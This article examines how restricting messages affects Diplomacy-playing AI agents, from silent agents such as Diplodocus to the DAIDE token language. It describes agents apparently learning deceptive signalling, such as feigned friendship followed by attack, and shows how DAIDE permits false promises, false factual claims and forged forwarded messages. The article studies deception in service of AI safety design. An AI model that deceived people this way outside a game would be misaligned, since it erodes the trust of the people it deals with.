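# Restricted negotiation channels in Diplomacy-playing agents

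## The game, its negotiation phase and the ways to restrict it

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. It has no dice or cards. Before each turn the players talk, usually in private. Then they write their moves in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The rules don't oblige anyone to do what they said they would. Players call the messages they exchange "press".

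Computer scientists have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s, often on a simpler version with no talking (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*). Part of the attraction is that the interests of any two players overlap for a while and then stop overlapping, whereas most game-playing research deals with two-player games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to negotiate.

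*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes the versions with and without press as identical except for the ability to communicate, because players may submit any legal move whatever they said beforehand. A researcher can therefore widen or narrow the negotiation channel (everything an agent can use to influence another player before the moves go in) without changing the rest of the game. Comparing agents built for different versions still isn't a perfectly controlled experiment, since the agents differ in many other ways.

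### Units, orders and support

Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each keep one army or fleet on the board. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 neutral. Turns alternate between Spring and Fall. After each Fall turn, the players count their centres. A power with more centres than units may build new units, and a power with fewer must disband the excess. A power wins by holding 18 centres, but the surviving powers can also agree to share a draw. Once the neutral centres are taken, usually within the first few turns, a power can only grow by taking centres from other powers.

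On each turn a player writes one order per unit. The most important orders are hold, move and support. Every unit has a strength of one, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence. If the two are equal, nobody moves. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's move or defence. It must be next to the province where that unit is moving or holding, and able to move there itself. Support for a move counts only if it matches the move the other unit actually makes. The supported unit may belong to a different power.

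A lone unit can therefore never push another unit out of a province. A power with three or four units, surrounded by neighbours with as many, soon runs out of things it can do alone, and the easiest source of extra strength is a neighbour's unit in the right place. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) states that a player needs help from others to survive but must "eventually stand alone" to win. Both allies therefore know that any alliance aimed at an outright win must end.

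The rules allow 30 minutes of negotiation before the first turn and 15 before each later one. Players may say anything and may put agreements in writing, but nothing they say or write is binding. In one of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player lies to Germany, saying that the Russian army will leave Prussia, and then orders it to hold. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. The army can't enter an occupied province, so it stays in Berlin and blocks the fleet, and both moves fail.

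### One position: the attack on Belgium

A small position can show what negotiation does. England holds Belgium, a supply centre, with one unit. France has an army in Picardy and Germany has one in the Ruhr, both of which border Belgium. Burgundy, an empty French province with no supply centre, lies between Picardy and the Ruhr. It is Spring, and no other unit takes part.

France orders the army in Picardy to move to Belgium, and England orders its unit to hold. What happens next depends on Germany.

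| German order for the army in the Ruhr | French attack | English defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 | Nothing moves |
| Support Picardy to Belgium | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | France enters Belgium; the English unit must retreat or disband |
| Move to Burgundy | 1 | 1 | The French attack fails; Germany is in Burgundy |

France can take Belgium only with Germany's support, while England just needs Germany to do nothing, so both have a reason to court the German player. To support France, Germany has to know that France will attack from Picardy this turn, because a support order for any other move is void.

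If Germany promises the support but orders the army to Burgundy instead, the French attack on Belgium fails, and a German army stands next to Paris and Marseilles, two of the three centres where France can build new units. In the Fall it can attack either, and France has to guess which one to guard. The promise mattered because a wary France could have sent the Picardy army to Burgundy, where it would have met the German army at equal strength and kept it out.

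When the players reveal their orders, all seven see that Germany moved to Burgundy. If Germany's promise was private, only France and Germany know that the move was a betrayal. France can tell the others, but they have no particular reason to believe it. A lie is a message that the sender doesn't believe when sending it, so even France can't tell from the move whether Germany lied. The German player may have meant the promise and then got a better offer from England.

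### Cheap talk

Economists call messages like Germany's cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the term for messages that do not directly affect payoffs and commit nobody. Such messages can still affect payoffs indirectly. A German offer of support moves no unit, but France may write different orders after hearing it, and those orders help decide who owns Belgium.

Whether the listener should believe such talk depends on what the speaker wants the listener to think. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a firm that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can simply ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the firm will learn nothing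 from her claim. If she would like to exaggerate a little but not a lot, the firm can still learn something from imprecise statements.

Taken as a single turn, the Belgium position looks like the case where Sally's word is worthless. A Germany that means to help wants France to attack Belgium, since otherwise its support is wasted. A Germany that means to cheat wants the same attack because it leaves Burgundy open, so it sends the same message.

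France has to rely on its own estimate, p, of the chance that Germany will keep its word. Let g be what Belgium is worth to France and l the damage that a German army in Burgundy would do. The cautious move to Burgundy gains and loses nothing, so attacking is better when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, or p is greater than l/(g + l). This means p must be above one-half if the damage equals the gain, and above two-thirds if the damage is twice the gain. These values are invented, but they show how the possibility of betrayal can stop a deal that both sides would have honoured.

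In practice, players sometimes believe each other. The game lasts many turns, and if Germany wants French help next year, it risks losing that help by cheating now. The offer is also more plausible if the board shows that England is the greater threat to Germany. Farrell and Rabin describe listeners who take words in their usual meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. There is no obvious reason to expect the same restraint from a program trained only to win.

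### Three things a designer can restrict

To reduce deception in Diplomacy or make the game simpler to program, a designer can limit what players may say, who hears it, or whether players can break promises. Hobby players had tried versions of all three, and researchers' restrictions fall into the same categories.

The most drastic limit on what players may say is silence. Players call this version "gunboat", and researchers call it no-press play. "Gunboat" used to mean anonymous play. In the version described in *The Gunboat Variant* (1991), a help file for games run by e-mail, players didn't know who the others were but could still exchange messages through the adjudicator, which processes the orders. Players can still form alliances without messages. The playing site vDiplomacy advises gunboat players to signal friendly intentions by not attacking, or by trying to support another player's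 units, and to look for the same signs in other players' orders.

Players disagree about whether that counts as negotiation. Octavious and rokakoma (2018) took opposite sides in the forum thread *Is it still Diplomacy if there is no press*. Rokakoma held that support orders, the choice of what to build and the emptying of a border province are all ways to negotiate, and that players can and do betray the partners they win this way. Octavious replied that without words nobody can make a promise, so nobody can break one: "It is possible to mislead, but impossible to lie." Both seem right. In the Belgium position, a silent Germany can betray France without breaking a promise by supporting the French attack unasked in the Spring, letting France conclude that Germany is friendly, and moving into Burgundy in the Fall.

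Fixed-vocabulary press falls between silence and free speech. Players build messages from a set list of tokens under a grammar. The best-known example is DAIDE, a formal language for Diplomacy programs. If the list has tokens for units, provinces and the support order, Germany can express its promise to France completely, whether the promise is sincere or false. Players can't express flattery, excuses or talk of old grudges unless the list includes tokens for them. Free-text press removes this limit, and Cicero, Meta's agent from 2022, played this version against people.

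Under the "Wilson" rule, presumably named after the American president who called for open diplomacy, players may say anything but must say it in front of everyone. Online sites call this public press. Germany can still lie, but it can't promise support to France and neutrality to England without both hearing. If it breaks a promise to one player, the other five know. The rule also makes honest cooperation harder, because France and Germany have to plan a supported attack on Belgium while England listens. If England has a fleet in the North Sea, it can order that fleet to support the unit in Belgium. Attack and defence then both have a strength of two, and the attack fails.

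Other variants limit who can talk to whom or hide who sent a message. A player in the thread that includes Octavious and rokakoma describes "touch", in which players can talk only to those whose units are adjacent to theirs. Picardy and the Ruhr aren't adjacent, so if these were the only units on the board, France and Germany couldn't talk to each other, while England could talk to both. The same player mentions "black press", in which all messages are anonymous. France would then receive an offer of German support but couldn't tell whether Germany had sent it.

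A player can't break a binding agreement, because the rules or the agents' own code remove the forbidden orders from the list of orders the player can submit. DeepMind's agents negotiated agreements of this kind, which Kramár and colleagues call contracts. The illustration in their paper includes a ban on moving a unit from the Ruhr to Burgundy.

Much depends on which orders the agreement covers, as a variant for human players shows. In Birsan's *Formal Diplomacy*, players write down declarations of alliance or war and reveal them before they write their orders. Powers that declare neither are neutral. Allies cannot dislodge each other's units or take over each other's centres, but they may move through each other's provinces, so an allied Germany could still march into Burgundy. It couldn't capture Paris from there while the alliance lasted, but it could cancel the alliance at the next round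 of declarations, with its army already in place. Neutral powers may not enter each other's home provinces or support each other's units, so neutrality would keep Germany out of Burgundy but also rule out the joint attack on Belgium. No status obliges an ally to give the help it promised. The rule does remove the surprise, since Germany has to announce the break before it can seize a French centre.

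Set against the three kinds of restriction, the main versions look like this:

| Version | What players may say | Who hears it | Can a player break a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-press play ("gunboat") | Nothing | Nobody, though all see the orders afterwards | There are no explicit promises |
| Public press ("Wilson") | Anything | Everyone | Yes |
| Fixed-vocabulary press | What the tokens and grammar allow | Usually the powers addressed | Yes |
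| Binding agreements | In DeepMind's version, offers of contracts | The two powers concerned | No |
| Free-text press | Anything | The powers addressed | Yes |

The versions differ from each other in more than one way. DeepMind's agents with binding agreements can't chat, so they differ from a free-text agent in both the messages they can send and whether their agreements are enforced. Any difference in behaviour could come from either.

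One general idea for making AI agents safe is to shrink an agent's action space, the set of things it can do, without changing its goals. In Diplomacy, Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal actions in a turn between 10^21 and 10^64, counting orders alone. Messages are also part of the action space, and Farrell and Rabin treat the decision to "say something" as a choice from a very large set of actions. An agent that can't phrase a false promise, or can't act against a true one, may deceive less. Or it may pursue the same advantage with its remaining moves, as the silent Germany does. A restriction that prevents the march into Burgundy may also prevent the joint attack on Belgium. Each version should therefore be tested for whether narrowing an agent's messages makes it less deceptive, and how much cooperation and playing strength are lost.

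## Play without messages

Much of the progress on Diplomacy agents came in no-press play, where an agent only has to turn a position into a set of orders. This is still hard because there are so many legal actions and six other players choose theirs at the same time. Until 2019 the best programs relied on hand-written rules.

### Copying human players

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, replaced rule-based play with a neural network, DipNet, trained to predict the players' orders in 156,468 games between people. About two-thirds of the games came from the version with private messages, but the dataset left the messages out. The network takes in the board and the orders from the last round of movement, which hint at who is friendly with whom. It writes orders one unit at a time, and each order depends on the ones already written, so one army can support a move already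 ordered for another.

The result is a policy, a function that gives the probability of each possible action in a given position. DipNet predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when it was given the player's preceding orders, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders.

To compare two agents, researchers usually give one power to the first and the other six to copies of the second. If the agents are equally good, the single one should get a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, the strongest rule-based program, while Albert won 5.8% against six copies of DipNet. Paquette and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning through self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself and training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely. This produced no clear gain in the agent's overall rating.

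### Replying to likely orders

An imitator copies people's blunders along with their good moves. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, improved on imitation with a method they call sampled best response. A best response is the action that does best against whatever the other players are going to do. Nobody can compute it exactly in a game this large, so the agent approximates it:

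1. It samples some candidate actions for its own power from a policy.
2. It samples B combinations of orders for the other six powers, also from a policy.
3. It works out the position that would follow from each candidate c and each combination b_k, and scores it with a value function V, a network that estimates each player's chance of winning.
4. It picks the candidate with the highest average score, Q(c) = (1/B) Σ V(position after c and b_k).

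In the earlier example of the French army in Picardy, suppose that B is 10 and the sampled German orders are two supports for the attack on Belgium, five holds and three moves to Burgundy. If g is the value of Belgium to France and l is the damage from a German army in Burgundy, the attack scores (2g − 3l)/10. The cautious move to Burgundy scores zero, so France attacks if g is more than 1.5 times l. Germany has promised nothing, so France relies entirely on how often the policy predicts that a player in Germany's position would help.

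The agents then play many games in which they choose orders this way. Training adjusts the networks to predict those choices and the results of the games, and the cycle, called policy iteration, starts again with the stronger networks. Anthony and colleagues tried three versions of it. One copy of the resulting agents scored between 19.4% and 26.4% against six copies of DipNet, while one copy of DipNet scored at most 2.3% against six of theirs. All the opponents were programs. The agents were still fairly easy to exploit, since an opponent tuned to beat them could win up to 48% of games against six copies.

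### Searching for an equilibrium

A best response works well only if it is based on an accurate prediction of the other players' moves. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which treats the other six players as optimisers too. On each turn it looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

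The agent starts from a "blueprint", a policy that imitates the better players in 46,148 games from the site webdiplomacy.net. For each power, it lists the actions the blueprint rates most likely, usually five per unit. To score a combination of actions, it uses the blueprint to play the game forward for another two or three rounds of movement, then applies a value function to the resulting position.

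SearchBot then runs a procedure called regret matching over these lists. An action's regret is the amount by which it would have outscored the policy in use so far. In each round, SearchBot draws an action for every player from that player's current policy π, and updates the regret R of each action a:

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a, others) − Σ π(a′) v(a′, others)

Here v is the player's score, "others" stands for the actions drawn for the other six, and the sum is the average score of the current policy. In the next round, each action with positive regret gets a probability proportional to that regret. After several hundred or several thousand rounds, SearchBot plays the policy this produces for its own side. Mathematicians have proved that this procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but the proof doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy,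 so only experiments can show whether it works there.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webdiplomacy.net and scored 26.6%, where the average player scores 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of games, so the agent was not quite the same throughout. Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses by playing against six copies of a bot. In 35 games with each bot, they averaged 39.1% against DipNet but only 5.7% against SearchBot. Everything they scored against SearchBot came from the five games they played as France.

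### Learning without human games

Training for DipNet, SearchBot and the agents from Anthony and colleagues began with human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without them. DORA starts with random networks and plays against itself. On each turn it computes an approximate equilibrium by regret matching and trains its networks on the result. An untrained network rarely proposes good actions, so DORA also creates new ones by randomly changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in its best current actions. It then adds the new action that does best against the current equilibrium to the set it considers.

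In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% over 26 games. The seven-player results look contradictory. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, a little below the 14.3% that equal players would average, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA by the same method with a different random seed, and each version scored below 8% among six copies of the other.

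Their explanation is that each group of agents settles on its own conventions. In the Belgium position, France and Germany can take the province from England in two ways, with either army attacking and the other supporting it.

| | Germany supports Picardy to Belgium | Germany attacks Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks Belgium** | France takes Belgium | Both attacks fail |
| **France supports Ruhr to Belgium** | Both supports are void | Germany takes Belgium |

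A group of agents will do fine whether its western power always attacks or its eastern power does. But an agent from the first kind of group, playing France among agents from the second, will attack Belgium at the same time as Germany and fail, because it can't ask what the others intend. This problem never arises in the two-player game France against Austria, because neither player has anybody to cooperate with.

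Human players also have conventions, which an agent trained only against copies of itself can't learn. More self-play doesn't help, since it makes the agent better at its own conventions. The same is true for an agent that starts with human data and then drifts away from it. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent starting from networks that imitated people, and got their best results by keeping the part that proposes actions frozen during training games. That version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

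### Staying close to human play

The next agent, Diplodocus, was an attempt to get the strength of self-play without the drift. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, changed what each player in the search tries to maximise. A player with policy π gets its expected score minus a penalty,

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

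where τ is a policy that imitates people, KL measures how far π strays from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the search has run long enough, the probability of an action a is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its average score.

To illustrate the effect of λ with invented numbers, suppose that human players in Germany's position support the French attack 10% of the time and hold the other 90%, and that supporting would raise Germany's expected score by two percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives support a probability of 12%. At 0.01 the probability is 45%, and at 0.001 support is practically certain. The smaller λ is, the more readily the player departs from human habit to gain even a small advantage.

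People differ in this respect, so Diplodocus models each player as having a λ drawn at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it uses the lowest value for its own orders, so it plays close to the best reply against opponents it models as roughly human. It also uses this search during self-play, so that its value function learns what a position is worth among human-like players rather than among copies of DORA.

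For the main test, Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games with 62 people of widely varying skill. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was present but not which power it controlled, and they earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to gang up on it. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
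| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the λ values used in training. BRBot was trained only to beat a model that imitates people. The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the order of the top agents is uncertain, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only expert-level play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, calls Diplodocus superhuman, a stronger claim than this tournament can support.

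DORA's poor results fit the explanation based on conventions. Three expert players reviewed a sample of the games without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA signalled well with its support orders but misjudged what humans would do and didn't allow for their vindictiveness. As Turkey, it kept playing as if Russia wouldn't attack. But all three experts also criticised its tactics or its choice of fights, so conventions may not be the only problem.

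More recent work has mostly reduced the training this kind of agent needs. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. The training data came from games that DipNet had played, with scores from a search like the one in Diplodocus. In no-press play, DipLLM beat the model that picks moves for Cicero, Meta's free-text agent, after training on about 1.5% as much data. (Xu and colleagues had to estimate the amount of data Cicero used from its hardware use.) Because the opponents were other programs and conventions matter so much, this result isn't good evidence of how DipLLM would do among people.

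### What cooperation survives

These agents exchange no messages, but they can still signal to each other through their orders, as humans do in gunboat games. The signals Paquette and colleagues list include supporting another power's units to show friendliness, placing units threateningly to declare war, and ordering a convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw.

Some games also let players submit illegal orders, which have no effect. Russia might order its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, which is impossible, to suggest that France attack England. Such an order works almost like a message because it can refer to any place on the map and uses up at most one unit's turn. A truly silent version of the game therefore has to block impossible orders as well as chat.

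Paquette and colleagues measured cooperation by counting support orders. The first column below gives the share of all support orders that went to another power's unit. The second gives the share of these foreign supports that were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them. The third is their product, expressed as effective foreign supports per 100 support orders.

| Players | Support for another power | Effective share | Effective foreign supports per 100 |
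|---|---|---|---|
| People, no press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1 |
| People, public press | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4 |
| People, private press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5 |

People support each other about as often in games without messages as in games with private messages, but the support makes a difference only a third as often. Part of the gap must come from supports that don't match the other player's move. Another part may come from supports meant only to show goodwill, which count as ineffective even if the other player understands them. The comparison also isn't an experiment, since different people may prefer different versions of the game. Still, a threefold difference is large, and games with only public messages are much closer to games without messages than to games with private ones.

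Self-play training led DipNet to support other powers more often, but its support was less useful. Paquette and colleagues interpret this as a loss of cooperation, which agrees with earlier findings that simple reinforcement learning fails to find cooperative strategies.

Later agents got better at signalling. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, commented on some of SearchBot's games for Gray and colleagues. In one, SearchBot played Russia and seemed to have arranged an alliance with Turkey purely through its moves, which Goff found "impressive for an AI". Then it built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, where an army would have been more useful and wouldn't have alerted the Turkish player.

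### Belgium in silence

The joint attack on Belgium shows why support often fails without messages. France has to order the attack, and Germany has to guess the exact move and order support for it. If each is equally likely to do its part or something else, the attack succeeds one time in four. A message or one of the contracts that DeepMind's agents negotiate would remove the guesswork. Without either, France can show Germany where it wants help by attacking alone in the Spring, even though that attack fails. Germany can then support a second attack in the Fall, although France has left Burgundy open in the meantime.

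Suppose instead that Germany guesses right in the Spring. The French army enters Belgium, and the English unit disbands. France doesn't own Belgium yet, because the players count centres only after the Fall turn. So in the Fall France can hold in Belgium or order the army to Burgundy to keep the Germans out.

If Germany stays where it is, holding wins Belgium, worth g, and moving to Burgundy throws it away. If Germany moves to Burgundy, holding wins Belgium but lets the Germans in, for a total of g − l. Moving to Burgundy would then be the better choice, because the two armies would block each other and the French one would stay in Belgium, which gives France the full g. Let q be the chance that Germany stays put. Holding is better when

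g − (1 − q)l > (1 − q)g, which is the same as q > l/(g + l).

This is the same threshold as for a spoken promise, but France now has to estimate q from what Germany did in the Spring.

Suppose France initially thinks Germany is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and expects a friendly Germany to give unrequested support 60% of the time and a hostile one 20% of the time. After seeing the support, France should raise q, the probability that Germany is friendly, to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. That is enough to justify holding even if the damage would be twice the gain. But if hostile players learn to give support as often as friendly ones, q returns to 50% and support no longer helps France distinguish between them.

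Such signals can stay informative when the sender gives something up to make them. Germany's army gave up its own move to help France, whereas sending a message requires no such sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice varies a lot, however. A unit with nothing better to do can support a neighbour's unit to hold, turn after turn, and lose nothing, which is close to what economists call cheap talk.

Building the wrong kind of unit weakens a player's position much more. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus liked to play Germany, usually a land power, with mostly fleets. This left its border with France weak. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. Zijlstra thought the fleets were also a strong offer of alliance, and that a human expert would be reluctant to commit so much to it.

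### Can a silent agent deceive?

Zijlstra also remembers the opposite kind of signal, from a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early, which most players would take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units to hold, for no tactical purpose he could see. He took this as an offer to work together, began to cooperate and left himself a little open, "at which point it immediately launched a crippling attack on me".

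Diplodocus broke no promise, so this can't be lying as the forum players in the earlier dispute understood it. It is still reasonable to call it deception, because Zijlstra formed a false belief from what Diplodocus did and acted on it, and Diplodocus benefited. Among experienced players, a pointless support order has a fairly settled meaning, and Diplodocus learned partly from games in which people use it that way. People can also deceive without speaking, for example by nodding when asked whether unsafe ice is safe.

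There are also good reasons not to use the word. A friendly gesture doesn't commit anyone to a particular order on a particular turn, and Diplomacy players know that alliances end. More importantly, Diplodocus may not have planned anything. It computes its orders afresh each turn, and one of the reviewers in the 2022 tournament complained that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every time. Supporting Austria may have been its best action on one turn and attacking Austria on the next. The penalty for straying from human play is another possible innocent explanation, since it makes human habits more likely whether or not they serve a purpose.

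BRBot's behaviour is harder to explain as imitation, because its training rewarded it for scoring against imitated humans, not for resembling one. The same reviewer said it "hyperactively" signalled friendship to every neighbour while remaining ready to attack any of them, and found this a little duplicitous. That looks like what an agent would learn if goodwill signals make opponents lower their guard. However, the other two reviewers saw mostly random or nonsensical support orders, so the first reviewer may have read some of the duplicity into BRBot's moves.

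Zijlstra's recollection of a single game can't establish why the agent orders pointless supports. One could test this by retraining the agent next to a player whose orders never depend on its signals. If the supports disappear, their function was to influence the neighbour. If they persist, they are probably a habit copied from people.

The broader sense of deception seems more useful for judging a restriction on messages. It covers behaviour that reliably gives others false beliefs and profits from them, whether or not the agent planned it, and a deceived Austria loses the same centres in both cases. An agent can learn this behaviour in training without any part of its code representing a lie, because its value function only has to rate positions with a trusting neighbour highly.

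Without messages, every player can see the betrayal. Germany's friendly support, unlike a private promise, is on the public record, and so is its later attack. The other five players can take both into account when Germany next offers one of them support.

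## Messages in a fixed vocabulary

A small formal language lets players tell each other which attack they mean to support, and the programmer doesn't have to make a computer understand English. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, took this approach in the 1980s with a program called Diplomat.

### Diplomat

Diplomat negotiated with human players through four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) describes how it judged the suggestions. Some were very general, such as an English offer to France to cooperate against Germany. Diplomat quickly estimated the value of these and kept negotiating if there was any hope of gain. When a suggestion named provinces to attack or units to move, Diplomat searched for complete plans that fitted it, estimated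 what each side would gain, and compared the result with its other options. It was able to evaluate more than 70% of the suggestions it received, and asked for more details about the rest.

Diplomat broke agreements it had made in the formal language, as its human opponents did. Its makers could adjust how loyal, aggressive and willing to take risks it was. It also estimated these traits in other players to predict whether they would keep their agreements, and was right in 92% of 63 cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often its partners were loyal. If they kept 90% of their agreements, a program that trusted everybody would have been nearly as accurate.

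Kraus and colleagues also report that Diplomat played better than experienced players, many of whom couldn't guess which power it controlled. The test covered 100 seasons, or 50 game years at two seasons a year. That is about five games if each lasts ten years, which is little evidence of playing strength. In a later paper, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent*, Kraus and Lehmann describe the agent's five modules, most of them named after parts of a government, such as the Foreign Office.

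### How a DAIDE message travels

Diplomat's language was for one program, but in January 2002 a group of hobby programmers started the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) to give all programs a common one. David Norman explains in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* that no existing environment let programs play each other, or people, without human supervision. Norman wrote a server that runs the game and adapted the language from one in Daniel Loeb's Diplomacy Programming Project of the 1990s.

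A DAIDE message consists of three-letter tokens and brackets. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) defines the legal combinations. To negotiate, a program sends the server the token SND, a list of recipients and the message itself. If the grammar is correct, the server delivers the message under the token FRM, with the sender's name. Otherwise it returns the message under HUH, with ERR before the first incorrect token.

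The recipient can accept a proposal with YES, reject it with REJ, or refuse to answer with BWX ("none of your business"). A program can also reply HUH if it doesn't understand. When a proposal involves several powers, each recipient has to send its YES to the proposer and all the other recipients before the agreement counts.

At the start of the game, the server announces a language level. It treats any token from a higher level as a grammatical error. Each level includes everything below it:

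| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Orders only, with no negotiation |
| 10 | Proposals for peace, alliances and draws |
| 20 | Proposals for particular orders and for demilitarised zones |
| 30 | "And" and "or" |
| 40 | Plans for sharing out supply centres |
| 50 | "And" and "or" inside each other, and choices such as "two of these three" |
| 60 | Questions, opinions and demands |
| 70 | Requests for advice, such as how to attack a province |
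| 80 | Accusations of breaking one's word, and apologies |
| 90 | Agreements about stated future turns |
| 100 | "If", "then" and "else" |
| 110 | Favours owed, and control of one's units by another power |
| 120 | Forwarded messages |
| 130 | Requests for reasons, and explanations |
| 8000 | Any text |

Norman remarks that at level 130 players can discuss most things they could in plain English, except the weather.

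### The Belgium deal in tokens

In the Belgium position, France wants to attack from Picardy with support from the German army in the Ruhr. At level 30, Germany can offer the whole deal in one message:

`SND (FRA) (PRP (AND (XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((GER AMY RUH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))))`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SND (FRA) | Send this to France |
| PRP | I propose the following |
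| AND | Both of these, as a package |
| XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL) | The French army in Picardy moves to Belgium |
| XDO ((GER AMY RUH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL) | The German army in the Ruhr supports that army's move to Belgium |

The innermost brackets identify a unit by its owner, type and location. The next token gives the unit's action, such as MTO for a move or SUP for support. XDO turns an order into an "arrangement", DAIDE's term for something players can propose, negate or, at higher levels, ask about. France accepts the proposal by returning all of it inside YES.

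The message contains everything Germany needs for a valid support order, so the players no longer have to guess each other's moves. At level 10 Germany could only have suggested peace with France or an alliance against England. At level 20 it could have named both orders, but only in separate proposals, so France might have accepted one and rejected the other.

XDO applies only to the next turn in which the order is possible. France will still worry about Burgundy in the Fall, when it has to hold Belgium to gain the centre. It could ask for a third item in the package, DMZ (GER) (BUR), a promise by Germany to keep its units out of Burgundy in later turns too.

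### Lies that the grammar permits

Agents can already make false promises at level 10. Germany can propose peace, or answer YES to a French proposal, while preparing to attack. It may not even have to break its word openly, because concepts such as peace are only vaguely defined, according to the specification. The order proposals of level 20 remove most of this vagueness. If Germany has promised to support the attack on Belgium and marches into Burgundy instead, France will see the difference as soon as the server publishes the orders. But a precise promise is also more useful for deception, because France can tell from it exactly which army to send away from Burgundy.

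The token FCT lets an agent misstate a fact. The specification lists FCT at level 10 for unprompted statements and again at level 60 for answers to questions, and the grammar table seems to record a change from 60 to 10. With FCT (NOT (PCE (ENG GER))), Germany can tell France that it has no peace agreement with England, perhaps minutes after making one. France cannot check this because agreements are private. Level 60 adds THK ("I think"), and statements that use it are even harder to disprove.

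A player can also use FCT honestly, to announce without the other side's consent that an earlier agreement no longer holds. At level 10, a designer who banned FCT to prevent false statements would also remove the simplest way to call off a deal before breaking it.

At level 80, France can respond to the march into Burgundy by quoting Germany's promise and demanding an explanation. Germany's ready-made answers are that it knows, that it never sent the message, that the message and the move don't conflict, or that it is sorry. France has the original message, so it would recognise a false denial, but it couldn't tell whether an apology was sincere.

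The conditionals of level 100 allow promises that may never be tested. Germany can tell France, "If you leave Burgundy empty this Spring, I will support you in the Fall." If France moves into Burgundy, nobody will find out whether Germany meant it. Conditionals also allow bluffs. In the specification's example, England offers to help a Russian fleet into Sweden if Russia doesn't build a fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg. If Russia does build one, England insists on helping Germany into Sweden instead, but it may not intend to do either.

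Forged messages become possible at level 120. Germany could send France this:

`FRM (ENG) (GER) (PRP (ALY (ENG GER) VSS (FRA)))`

Suppose Germany forwards France a message in which England proposes an alliance with Germany against France. England may never have made the proposal, and under the specification there is "no guarantee that the forwarded message is genuine". France can rely on the server to show that Germany sent the forwarded copy, but has only Germany's word for the English message inside it. Forwarding therefore doesn't help much against liars. If France forwards Germany's broken promise to Russia, Russia can't distinguish it from a forgery. A different server could certify true copies, since it handles the original messages, but DAIDE has no token for that.

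Level 130 lets France ask Germany the reason for a proposal. Germany can answer POB, which means that the position on the board suggests it. This answer is plausible for nearly any proposal, whatever the real reason is.

The server passes on all these messages because it checks only whether they are grammatical and allowed at that level and time. It could detect a broken promise about an order, since it receives the proposal, the acceptance and the orders. It has 17 codes for faulty orders, such as a move to a province that isn't adjacent or an order to somebody else's unit, but none for an order that breaks an agreement.

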